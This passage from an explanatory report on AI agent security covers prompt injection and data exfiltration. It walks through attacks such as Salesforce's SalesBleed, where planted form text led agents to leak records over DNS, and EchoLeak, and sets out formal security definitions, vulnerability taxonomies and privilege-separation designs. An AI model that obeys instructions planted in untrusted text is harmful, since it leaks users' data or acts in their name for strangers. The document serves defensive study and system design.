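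Another set of weaknesses, SalesBleed, became public on 24 September 2026. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes the findings of the security company Zenity. The attack began with Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature that turns forms submitted by the public on a company's website into customer records. An attacker could put instructions in the form. When an agent later processed the record as part of its normal work, those instructions could make it look up other records and send their contents out.

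In their demonstration, Zenity's researchers extracted company names and deal sizes. They said the same attack could have retrieved anything the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts. The attacker needed neither a Salesforce login nor a stolen token.

The text crossed one boundary when the stranger submitted the form and another when the agent read the record. By then it was in the company's database, where an agent or its designer might easily mistake it for internal data. Looking up Dana's account records is safe from injection only if outsiders can't write to them, and the Web-to-Lead form is designed to let outsiders do that.

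The boundary between the agent and the outside world also failed. Salesforce's trusted-address control was supposed to remove unsafe links from the agent's output, but the attack sent data out through DNS, the internet's system for looking up site names. Zenity reported the weaknesses in June, and Salesforce fixed the gap in its link control on 18 August. The fix stopped the demonstrated theft, but strangers can still write text that an agent will read.

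三村 (2026), in the Japanese report *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, writes that besides exfiltrating data, an attacker could make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack. These messages might deceive employees even if they contained no private data.

### Noninterference and declassification

The leak was easy to identify in these two products because nobody wanted the data to go to an outsider. Leaks are harder to identify when an assistant is supposed to share information with outsiders. To prove that such an assistant doesn't leak, a designer needs a definition that separates the disclosures the user wanted from those an attacker added.

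The classic definition is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. It divides a system's inputs into secret and public ones for a given observer. The system satisfies it if any two runs that differ only in their secret inputs look the same to that observer.

For Dana's assistant, this test compares two situations that differ only in her savings account number. The stranger sends the same email in both. If he receives the same messages in both, he has learned nothing about the number. If the assistant sends him the number, the messages differ and the assistant fails.

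But the assistant also fails noninterference when the observer is Dana's accountant. He asks the same question in both versions and gets different answers, as Dana wanted. Dongol gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free times. It fails too, because its replies have to depend on the user's calendar. An assistant that only summarises mail for Dana can satisfy noninterference, since outsiders should receive nothing from it, but one that uses her data to answer outsiders can't.

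Declassification weakens noninterference by adding a release policy, which lists the information the observer may learn. If the policy releases only Dana's free hours this week, any two versions of her data with the same free hours must look the same to the observer, whatever else differs. So replies may vary with her free hours but not with her account number.

The drawback is that someone has to write a policy for each task. Dana only types, "Please answer my accountant's question." The policy would have to name the savings account number, but nobody knows the accountant wants it before reading his email. A broader policy could let the accountant see all her financial data, but a hostile message sent from his address could obtain all of it without violating the policy. Dongol also objects that a policy specifies what an agent may release, whereas he wants to know what a prompt injection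 adds.

Robust declassification is stricter and requires that an attacker cannot influence what the system releases. The calendar assistant fails this requirement even when nobody attacks it, because the sender's email determines whether the calendar is sent. It passes only if its designer explicitly approves using the email this way.

### Relative security

Dongol's alternative, relative security, comes from research on processors. To save time, a processor may run instructions before determining whether they are needed, and attacks such as Spectre exploit this to reveal secrets. Researchers therefore compared running each program this way with running it strictly in order, to see whether running ahead produced any new leaks.

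For agents, the comparison is with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same runtime monitor. The plan is a list of steps that a trusted planner derives from the user's request before anything untrusted arrives. The reference agent also reads the stranger's email, and may summarise it or decide whether it is a meeting request, but it never obeys instructions in it. In the real agent, the attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions and when it obeys them, so the result doesn't depend on a measured attack success rate.

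In this definition, a leak is a pair of runs in which:

1. the user's secrets differ
2. the attacker supplies the same text
3. the attacker observes different things.

The real agent is relatively secure if, for every leak it has, the reference agent also has a leak between the same two sets of secrets, even if the attacker has to send the reference agent a different text to produce it. In effect, the plan replaces the release policy, because anything an outsider could learn from the plan without an injection counts as permitted.

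In the Meeting Reply scenario, Alice has authorised her agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. The agent's plan is to read the calendar and an email, then send the calendar if the email is a meeting request. An attacker sends an email that doesn't ask for a meeting but tells the agent to send the calendar, and the model follows that instruction.

Suppose Alice is free on Tuesday in one run and on Thursday in another. The attacker sends the same email in both runs but receives different calendars, so the real agent has a leak. The reference agent sends nothing in response to this email. However, if the attacker had sent the reference agent a genuine meeting request, he would have received the Tuesday calendar in one run and the Thursday calendar in the other. The reference agent therefore has a matching leak, so the real agent is relatively secure against this injection.

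**Reset Code.** The agent now also has a private reset code from another task. Alice has never authorised it to send the code to people who want meetings. The attacker's email tells the agent to include the code, and the model follows that instruction.

This time the two runs have the same calendar but different codes, and the attacker receives a different code from the real agent in each. No email he writes can make the reference agent send the code, so he sees the same messages from that agent in both runs. The real agent is therefore not relatively secure, because it leaks the code and the reference agent does not.

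The model obeys the attacker in both examples, so a test that only counted obeyed injections would treat them alike. Dongol's comparison with older definitions gives these results:

| Definition | Meeting Reply | Reset Code |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Fails | Fails |
| Release policy that allows only the calendar | Passes | Fails |
| Robust declassification | Fails, unless the designer approves the test for a meeting request | Fails |
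| Relative security | Passes | Fails |

Relative security gives the same results here as a well-written release policy, without anyone having to write one. Dongol also proves that, under certain conditions, relative security holds when the monitor withdraws tools before the model can act on untrusted text. The proof checker Isabelle/HOL verified his results.

### Limits of the definition

Meeting Reply passes even though the agent did something Alice had not authorised. She agreed to share her calendar with people who wanted meetings, and the attacker didn't ask for one. Dongol accepts this because the attacker could have learned the same thing by falsely asking for a meeting. This is reasonable if a false request would have had no consequences for him, but less so if it would have had some, such as Alice seeing his name.

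In a more serious example, the plan lets an outsider guess a secret four-digit code once and learn only whether he is right, but an injection makes the real agent send him the whole code. If the code is 1234 in one run and 5678 in another, the reference agent can also reveal the difference, because an outsider who guesses 1234 gets "yes" in the first run and "no" in the second. The same is true for any other pair of codes. The real agent is therefore relatively secure, although the single guess allowed by the plan has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right if all codes are equally likely.

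Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, rules this out. The text sent to the reference agent may depend on what the attacker sent to the real one, but not on the secrets. For example, if the guess must be 0000 whatever the secret is, the reference agent answers "no" for both 1234 and 5678, so it doesn't reproduce the real agent's leak. Meeting Reply still passes because the same meeting request works for every calendar.

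Neither version protects a user from a bad plan. Another of Dongol's agents, Auto-Reply, sends the calendar in response to every email, and it passes because the reference agent does the same. Dana has a similar problem with the email about the accountant's new address. If her plan takes the address from incoming mail, the reference agent also sends the account number to the new address, without obeying any instruction, so the theft would count as part of the plan. Dongol recommends separately checking how much the reference agent can reveal, and proves that any limit on this also applies to a relatively secure agent, though someone still has to choose the limit.

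A monitor that denies every call makes the agent relatively secure but useless, so designers have to test separately whether the agent completes its tasks.

Relative security covers only what an attacker learns. If a stranger's email makes the assistant delete Dana's mail or pay a false invoice, and the stranger learns nothing about her secrets from the result, there is no leak to compare. Dongol explicitly excludes this kind of hijacking.

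The results also depend on correctly identifying what the attacker can see. Dongol assumes that showing the user a reply has no effect the attacker can see, and notes that loading an image, for example, would break this assumption. Image loading was one of the ways data leaked from Copilot. Someone who assumed that displaying a reply was private could have proved Copilot secure while it was leaking data.

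Finally, the definition requires a plan fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, and many agents have no such plan. Dana's assistant runs in a loop where the model chooses each call after reading the results of the previous ones, so there is no reference agent to compare it with. Dana could use a planning agent to answer her accountant, since the steps are predictable. But if she asks for help with everything urgent in her inbox, the assistant has to read the mail before anyone can know the steps.

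## How catalogues and vulnerability records classify these failures

Suppose the company that runs Dana's assistant learns that a stranger's email can make the assistant disclose her account number. To report the problem or look up known defences, the company's engineers need a name for it, and they will find several. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists weaknesses, which are faults in a product's design, code or configuration. MITRE's ATLAS lists techniques attackers use against AI systems. OWASP ranks risks to applications, and NIST classifies attacks on machine learning. A Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) record describes one specific flaw, usually in one product.

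### Weaknesses in CWE

The current edition, CWE 5.0, came out on 28 October 2026 and contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Prompt injection has had its own entry since November 2024, MITRE's *CWE-1427*, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. Its parent is the entry for command injection, so the catalogue classifies prompt injection as a form of code injection.

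MITRE's entry rates removing "misleading or dangerous characters" from input as highly effective, but building prompts that separate input from instructions as only moderately effective. Removing characters works in MITRE's example because the program should accept only weakness numbers and can reject everything else. Dana's assistant can't filter this way because it has to read emails written in ordinary sentences. Wang and colleagues trace prompt injection to a lack of privilege isolation between inputs with different levels of trust, and filtering characters doesn't provide that isolation.

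It is also unclear whether CWE-1427 covers the stranger's email. MITRE tells people who classify flaws that they might need a different entry if a product builds prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted, and gives indirect prompt injection as an example. Some people use CWE-1427 for such flaws anyway. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, applies it to a flaw in Eclipse Theia, a programming environment. Theia automatically loaded prompt files from any project a user opened, and these files could override its agent's standing instructions. An attacker only had to get someone to open a malicious project.

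The confused deputy has an entry too. MITRE's *CWE-441* describes a product that passes on a request without sufficiently preserving its original source, so that the request seems to come from the product. This becomes a vulnerability only under three conditions:

1. The product has different access from the party that sent the request.
2. The attacker can't make the request to the target directly.
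3. The attacker can create a request that the product doesn't intend to forward for him.

All three hold for Dana's assistant. But MITRE advises careful review before using this label, because a more specific entry may fit better. It also concedes that the confused deputy could be a fundamental aspect of most vulnerabilities with an active attacker, including SQL injection. In version 5.0, MITRE revised the description and shortened the name from "Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')" to "Unintended Proxy or Intermediary".

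The engineers could therefore file Dana's case under at least five entries, depending on what they think went wrong.

| CWE entry | The fault in Dana's assistant |
|---|---|
| CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting | The application put the email into the prompt without an effective separation |
| CWE-1426, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output | The application didn't check the call that the model proposed |
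| CWE-862, Missing Authorization | Nothing checked whether Dana had allowed this disclosure |
| CWE-250, Execution with Unnecessary Privileges | The assistant could reach every account and every recipient |
| CWE-441, Unintended Proxy or Intermediary | The mail service saw a request from Dana, not from the stranger |

These labels are compatible, and each points to a different repair. The last four repairs could work even if the model still followed the email's instructions. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a selection from the catalogue published in April 2026, contains 17 weaknesses, only four of them specific to AI. MITRE notes there that many reported AI vulnerabilities come from weaknesses common in all kinds of software, and that attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses they exploit.

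Real records also carry several labels. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* gives four to one flaw in 9router, a program that forwards requests to AI providers. The flaw let anyone reach parts of 9router without logging in, and possibly use the owner's stored provider credentials. Three labels concern the missing or weak login that let the attacker in. The fourth, CWE-441, concerns what 9router then did on the attacker's behalf.

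In this scheme, data exfiltration is mostly a consequence of a weakness. CWE-1427 lists "Read Application Data" among the possible impacts of prompt injection. The nearest weaknesses are CWE-200, "Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor", and CWE-201, "Insertion of Sensitive Information Into Sent Data". MITRE discourages people from using CWE-200 just to record that data got out, because that doesn't identify the mistake that exposed it. A record from GitLab, which hosts software projects, follows this advice. Its title names only the prompt injection, although GCVE shows that an attacker could use the injection to extract a private issue. Someone searching for data leaks by weakness could miss this record.

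MITRE's separate catalogue of countermeasures has an experimental page for CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, but the page links no countermeasures to the weakness. The Claude and GPT tests show that defences exist, so the catalogue is incomplete.

### Attackers' techniques in ATLAS

ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's immediate aims, such as "Credential Access" or "Exfiltration". An attack normally has several steps and so receives several labels. In the July 2026 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the theft of Dana's account number would look like this:

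1. The stranger's email is "LLM Prompt Injection".
2. The email causes the assistant to use its tools, which is "AI Agent Tool Invocation".
3. The assistant looks up the number, which is "Data from AI Services".
4. It mails the number to the stranger, which is "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation".

This sequence describes the event better than any single CWE label, but it doesn't identify the missing check. Two assistants with different faults could produce the same one.

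ATLAS also has separate labels for different ways of obtaining credentials. "Credentials from AI Agent Configuration" covers keys and tokens in an agent's settings, and "RAG Credential Harvesting" covers passwords that an agent can retrieve from internal documents. "Use Alternate Authentication Material" covers the later use of a stolen token. If an agent misuses a token that stays where it belongs, only the labels for prompt injection and tool use apply.

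MITRE gives each technique a maturity rating. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a realistic test, and "Realized" that attackers have used it in a real incident. "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation" is rated as realized, but "AI Agent Tool Invocation" only as demonstrated. This looks inconsistent, since the first seems to be a case of the second. It may be because the exfiltration entry also includes thefts through a malicious tool, which don't require the attacker to control the agent. Either way, a "Demonstrated" rating is not good evidence that no attacker has used a technique.

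MITRE uses ATLAS to look for patterns across incidents. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, describes how MITRE's team mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight, to find chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on and that defenders might therefore block. ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, is also starting to cover AI. Its October edition added techniques that target AI or use it, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

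### Risks and attacks in the OWASP and NIST lists

OWASP has two lists, each with ten categories. The *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025) ranks "Prompt Injection" first, "Sensitive Information Disclosure" second and "Excessive Agency" sixth. "Excessive Agency" means that an application has more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. In OWASP's example, which is close to Dana's case, an assistant that only has to summarise mail uses an extension that can also send it, and a hostile email exploits this. One email can fall under all three categories, because prompt injection is the cause, disclosure is the consequence, and excessive agency makes the consequence possible. CWE treats "Excessive Agency" as another name for CWE-250.

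The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) covers agents specifically. Its first three categories are "Agent Goal Hijack", "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" and "Identity and Privilege Abuse". Data exfiltration has no category of its own, but it can result from any of these three. The Frontier Model Forum has a shorter list of attack vectors: prompt injection, memory poisoning and tool supply chain compromise. It acknowledges some overlap, since a compromised tool can both run malicious code and inject text into the context.

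NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) separates cause from consequence more clearly, classifying attacks by method and by the attacker's objective. For generative AI, the methods include "Direct Prompting Attacks" and "Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks", and the objectives are "Availability Breakdown", "Integrity Violation", "Privacy Compromise" and "Misuse Enablement". The theft of Dana's account number is an indirect prompt injection attack with privacy compromise as its objective. If the same email made the assistant delete her mail, only the objective would change.

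| Scheme | Prompt injection | Token theft | Data exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE | Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting | Depends on the fault, e.g. Insufficiently Protected Credentials or Use of Hard-coded Credentials | Usually an impact; sometimes Insertion of Sensitive Information Into Sent Data |
| ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration; Unsecured Credentials | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation; LLM Response Rendering |
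| OWASP, LLM applications | Prompt Injection | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| OWASP, agentic applications | Agent Goal Hijack | Identity and Privilege Abuse | No category of its own |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Direct Prompting Attacks; Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks | No category of its own | Privacy Compromise, as an objective |

Token theft fits these classifications worst because it is mainly an ordinary computer security problem. OWASP's list for language-model applications counts credentials as one kind of sensitive information, so a stolen token falls in the same category as a stolen account number. However, the company can revoke a stolen token, while it can't undo the disclosure of an account number.

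### How a flaw gets a number and a score

A CVE number lets everyone refer to the same flaw. It usually comes about in three steps:

1. Someone reports the flaw to a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that the CVE Program allows to issue numbers. Microsoft and Google are authorities for their own products.
2. The authority decides whether the report describes a vulnerability. If it describes several that the vendor could fix independently, each normally gets its own number.
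3. The authority publishes a record with a description and the affected product and versions, often with a CWE label and a severity score.

The record for Theia covers versions before 1.71.0. Another covers Amazon's Strands Agents Tools before version 0.8.0, in which prompt injection could bypass the request for consent to run a command. The Strands record is one of only 19 that GCVE lists under CWE-1427. That is a poor count of prompt injection flaws because the CWE entry is recent and authorities can choose other labels.

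The severity score usually comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, one part of the score measures how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and another measures the damage. The formula adds the two, multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the damage extends beyond the resources managed by the vulnerable component's security authority, and rounds up to one decimal place.

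EchoLeak, the attack that extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with one email, scored 9.3. One set of ratings that gives this score describes an attack that works over the network, is easy to carry out, needs no account or user action, discloses a lot of data, alters a little, and reaches beyond the vulnerable component. These ratings give 3.89 for ease of attack and 4.72 for damage, so the score is 1.08 × (3.89 + 4.72), or 9.3.

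But the employee had to ask Copilot a question before it retrieved the hostile email. If the scorer counts this as user interaction, the exploitability subscore falls to 2.84 and the overall score to 8.2, which moves the flaw from "critical" to "high". CVSS was not written for cases where software reads the victim's email for them, so reasonable people could choose either rating.

CVSS has no metric for an attack's success rate. In version 3.1, an attack's complexity is low if attackers can expect repeatable success, and high if success depends on conditions outside their control. An injection that works once in a thousand attempts fits neither description well. OWASP has a project to extend CVSS with factors specific to agents, such as how independently they act.

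### A weakness that every model shares

It would be hard to write a CVE record for the underlying problem, which is that models sometimes follow instructions in untrusted text. The record would have to name almost every product that contains a language model, and if David C is right that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, it might never list a fixed version. Newer models resist far more attacks, but a CVE record lists a version as affected or unaffected, and a model that still occasionally fails does not clearly fit either status.

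The CVE record couldn't have a meaningful score either, because the consequences of CWE-1427 are, in MITRE's words, "entirely contextual". The same weakness might produce an offensive remark in one product and let an attacker run code in another. A CVE record also works best when one party can release a fix, but the model's developer doesn't know which tools a customer will connect, and the customer can't retrain the model. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for an agent's security among developers, deployers, tool suppliers, outside services and users.

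A CVE record can describe a specific fault in the software around the model. Theia could stop loading prompt files automatically, and Amazon could repair its consent step, but the model might be just as easy to deceive after either fix. A product with no open CVE records may therefore still be vulnerable to prompt injection, and a long list of records may only mean that the vendor publishes its fixes.

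### What AI vendors accept as a vulnerability

Vendors' own rules mostly count a failure as a vulnerability only if it harms someone other than the user. OpenAI's bug bounty, which has paid outsiders for reports since 2023, excludes the content of prompts and responses unless it has a further, verifiable effect on the security of a service. OpenAI explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It therefore treated a jailbreak as a research matter, but a leak of another customer's data as a vulnerability.

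Google made a similar distinction in October 2025, when it started a separate reward programme for AI flaws. The programme pays for reports of "rogue actions", in which an attack changes a victim's account or data, and of sensitive data exfiltration. Google asks people to report objectionable content through the product's feedback function instead, because fixing it requires analysing many examples over time.

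Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems comes closest to a policy on prompt injection. Microsoft rates a flaw critical if it lets an attacker inject instructions that extract another user's data or perform privileged actions in that user's name, without the victim having to do anything. If the victim has to click, the rating is important. The classification doesn't cover problems with content alone.

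These policies fit the definition of a trust-boundary failure, since all three companies ask whether the attacker reached something he had no right to. This is a sensible basis for deciding what to fix first, but a researcher who makes an agent obey a stranger's email and can't yet show any harm may get no reward and no CVE number, even though another tool could later make the same behaviour dangerous. Large vendors also assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products, so the company that would have to publish a record first decides whether to create one, though a researcher can appeal that decision within the CVE Program.

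### Three incidents

EchoLeak is the easiest of the three to classify, though it still needs several labels. In ATLAS's terms, the email was an LLM prompt injection, writing it to match many likely questions was "Retrieval Content Crafting", and sending data out through an image that loads automatically was "LLM Response Rendering". OWASP uses EchoLeak as an example of "Agent Goal Hijack". In NIST's terms, it would be an indirect prompt injection attack aimed at privacy compromise. Microsoft issued one CVE number for EchoLeak, although two separate checks had failed. That number doesn't cover the later ReLeak attacks on the same product.

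The Salesloft Drift theft, in which attackers used stolen tokens to export customers' Salesforce records, involved no known prompt injection. ATLAS's "Use Alternate Authentication Material" describes how the attackers got into the accounts, and "Unsecured Credentials" describes their search for more keys in the data. OWASP's "Identity and Privilege Abuse" fits only because Drift was an AI agent. NIST's taxonomy hardly applies, because nobody attacked a model. Google's account describes stolen tokens rather than a flaw in a particular product version, so a CVE record would have little to describe. A count of AI vulnerabilities could therefore omit one of the most damaging incidents involving an agent's credentials.

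The third incident is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to a November report by Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that Binance's tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

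The job interviews are social engineering, which ATLAS covers under "Impersonation" and "Phishing". The AI tool is harder to classify because "hijacked" can mean several things.

| How the attackers might have taken control | Type of failure | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| They put instructions in text that the tool read | Prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection |
| They used a stolen token to give it orders | Token theft | Use Alternate Authentication Material |
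| They got into a computer and changed the tool's settings | Ordinary intrusion | Modify AI Agent Configuration |
| They tampered with something the tool relied on | Supply-chain compromise | AI Agent Tool Poisoning |

The public record doesn't show which of these happened, or whether several did. It also doesn't show what authority the tool had, or whether it approved transfers, exposed keys or only helped the attackers move around inside the company. If the tool exposed keys, the theft included data exfiltration, but if it approved transfers, the main failure was an unauthorised action and the attackers may not have needed to learn any secret. Until Binance or investigators publish those details, the theft is evidence that an exchange's own AI tool can become part of an attack, but not that prompt injection caused the $6.3 billion loss.

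## Privilege separation

Dana's assistant can reach every account and every recipient, but it needs only one of each to answer her accountant. The classical remedy is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Every program and user should have only the privileges that the job requires, so that a mistake or an attack does less damage.

But this job requires reading mail, looking up an account and sending a reply, and a program with all three permissions can still misuse them together. Privilege separation goes further by splitting the program so that the part that reads text from strangers lacks the dangerous permissions.

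### A login server in two parts

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split OpenSSH, a program that lets people log in to a computer over the internet. Strangers can send it data before proving who they are, yet it needs the machine's highest privileges to check passwords and open sessions. A programming error almost anywhere in it could therefore give a stranger control of the machine. The divided version works like this:

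1. An unprivileged process handles all the network traffic. It can't open any files.
2. When it needs something that requires privilege, such as a password check, it sends a request to a privileged process called the monitor.
3. The monitor checks whether the request is valid at this stage of the login. It accepts some requests only once, and shuts down if it receives a forbidden one.
4. After a successful login, a new process takes over the session with that user's privileges and no others.

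The requests are deliberately narrow: the unprivileged process can ask the monitor to sign something with the server's private key, for instance, but it can't ask for the key. After the split, about two thirds of the code, including outside libraries, ran without special privilege, and logging in took about as long as before. Provos and colleagues also examined security flaws in earlier versions, including one in a compression library that no review of OpenSSH's own code could have found. The split would have contained these flaws, even those nobody knew about when the split was made.

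OpenSSH's monitor is ordinary code that reads short requests in a fixed format. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process can send it bad requests, but persuasive wording in them has no effect on it. Browser developers follow the same approach, and Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* recommends that a high-privilege process handle only simple, well-defined messages. Agents are harder to split because the privileged part is often a language model too, and a persuasive message in English can change what it does.

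### What a model may do after reading

The OpenSSH process that handles a user's connection has no privileges until the user logs in, and then it has that user's privileges. The rule that David C quoted applies the same principle to agents by limiting a model that has read a party's text to that party's privileges.

Two things complicate privilege separation for agents. First, a login server learns from the password whose privileges to use, but *Agent security in the enterprise* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that an agent's valid credential doesn't establish which actions anyone has authorised. Second, an agent's privileges have to stay low for as long as untrusted text remains in its context. If Dana's assistant has read messages from her accountant and from a stranger, it should have only the privileges that both have, which is almost none. Lowering a single agent's privileges this way would stop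 it from doing most of its work, so designers divide the work instead.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the requirement more strictly in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to meet this standard reliably. Their six patterns are for agents with narrower jobs.

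| Pattern | What is isolated | What an injection can still change | What becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model, from the results of the actions it chooses | Which listed action runs, if the attacker can write the request | Anything not on the list, and any task where a result determines the next step |
| Plan-then-execute | The choice of actions, from everything the agent reads later | The contents of the planned actions, and any argument the plan leaves open | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds |
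| Map-reduce | Each outside document, from the others and from the tools | The result for that one document | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents with short answers |
| Dual model | The model that has tools, from all outside text | Any value that the other model produces, such as a summary or a draft | Tasks where the model with tools has to understand the outside text |
| Code-then-execute | A program written in advance, from the data it will process | The data that passes through the program | Tasks that nobody can program before seeing the data |
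| Context minimisation | The final answer, from the user's original words | The query or action that those words lead to | Answers that respond to details the application has deleted |

The action selector only lets the model pick from a fixed list of actions. A shop's support agent might have three, such as fetching a link to the customer's last order. The model never reads the shop's data, so text in that data can't influence it. However, the developer has to write every action in advance. Dana's agent could have an action that sends her accountant her savings account number, but she would have to read his email herself to know that she should choose it.

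Map-reduce suits large collections of documents. Suppose Dana wants all of this month's invoices sent to an accounting department. The application gives each file to a separate model with no tools, which answers only whether the file is an invoice. The next step sends the files marked "yes". An attacker can write a file that tricks the model into marking it as an invoice, but a fake invoice would have the same effect. This protection depends on the last step sending the files without reading them. If a model with an email tool opened them to write a covering note, it would be exposed to the hostile text.

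Context minimisation mainly defends against prompt injection by the user. For example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to win a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the application then deletes the request from the model's context, so the model writes the quote from the database results alone. In a medical chatbot, the application could delete the patient's message but keep the model's summary of the symptoms. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that this summary could still carry an injection. Deleting the summary as well would remove that route, but then the model couldn't use anything the patient said in its answer.

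### Sending today's schedule to the boss

Suppose Dana asks her assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, John Doe. Under plan-then-execute, the model settles on two tool calls before it sees the calendar. One reads today's entries, and the other emails john.doe@company.com, with the body still blank. Outsiders can send Dana invitations, so the calendar may contain a stranger's text. When the model reads the entries to fill in the body, that text can't add a third call or change the recipient.

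It can change the body to anything. John might receive an email from Dana's address asking him to approve a payment or ignore a security alert, and he would have good reason to believe it. The body could also contain another injection for John's own assistant. Dana's data stays confidential because the stranger learns nothing about her day, but the attack compromises the integrity of the message sent in her name.

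Even the recipient is safe only because Dana named him. If she instead asks the assistant to reply to a stranger's email, her own plan sends the reply to the stranger. Hidden text in his email could then make the assistant look for more sensitive information and conceal it in the reply using invisible characters.

A short list of tools can also allow more than it seems to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. An injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive. The assistant therefore has to commit to the important arguments as well as the commands.

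Code-then-execute replaces the list with a program, which the model writes before it sees any outside data. For Dana's request, it could look like this:

```
schedule = read_calendar(today)
message  = model_without_tools("Write this up as an email", schedule)
send_email(to = "john.doe@company.com", body = message)
```

The body is as exposed as before, but anyone can now see where each piece of data goes, and ordinary software can check it, for instance by labeling the data. A program can also contain loops and conditions. If Dana wants to tell her regular collaborators that she will be on holiday, a program can email everyone on the list it finds, even if nobody knows in advance how many people that will be.

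Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email assistant's choice and order of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data, so an assistant that plans ahead would lose little usefulness. This seems right for the schedule and the holiday notice, but less convincing for a request to deal with everything urgent in an inbox. In their database example, an agent that writes all its queries in advance and never reads the results can't notice when those results fail to answer the question.

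### The dual-model design

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the agent between two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never reads outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. Between them is a controller, which is ordinary software. If Dana asks for a summary of her latest email, the design works as follows:

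1. The controller passes her request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email, to be stored under the name $VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it. It tells the privileged model only that $VAR1 is ready.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
5. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model, and stores the answer as $VAR2.
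6. The privileged model asks the controller to show Dana the words "Your latest email, summarised:" followed by $VAR2.
7. The controller replaces the name with the summary and displays it.

Programmers call this passing values by reference, because the privileged model handles only a name that refers to the text. If the email contains an instruction to delete Dana's mail, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. It can still write a false summary. Its output could also persuade Dana to copy her data to an attacker's website, which Willison lists among the design's weaknesses.

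Passing values by reference protects the choice of tools better than it protects their arguments. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the quarantined model finds an email address in untrusted text, and the privileged model then sends a message to that address without seeing it. The stranger could exploit this by writing to say that the accountant's firm has moved and giving a new address. The privileged model would follow Dana's request and send her account number to the address in $VAR3, which the stranger supplied.

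Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes the software more complicated and the assistant less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model removes the protection. The design also fails if Dana pastes a stranger's text into her own request.

### Numbers and fixed choices

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) describes an agent that repairs software in response to bug reports. Because anyone can file a report, a strict dual-model design keeps the reports from the privileged model. That model then has to identify the bug without the report, possibly among thousands of files. Giving it the whole report as a variable, $VAR1, doesn't help with the repair, because it can't read the variable's contents.

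Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model answer, but only with whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer has approved. None of these has room for an instruction, but a long enough series of numbers could encode text, so the developer also limits how many values an answer may contain. For a bug report, the answer might give the file, the line number and the type of bug. A shopping agent would receive two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. Willison had already allowed an exception for fixed categories, and Jacob and colleagues made it the main channel between the models. They built agents for shopping, scheduling and bug fixing, and report that no injections succeeded and the agents remained useful.

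They explicitly leave out attacks that mislead the agent with false information. A fake review can still earn a 10, and a false bug report can send the agent to the wrong file. Misleading the agent gives an attacker much less power than giving it orders, but it may be all the attacker wants.

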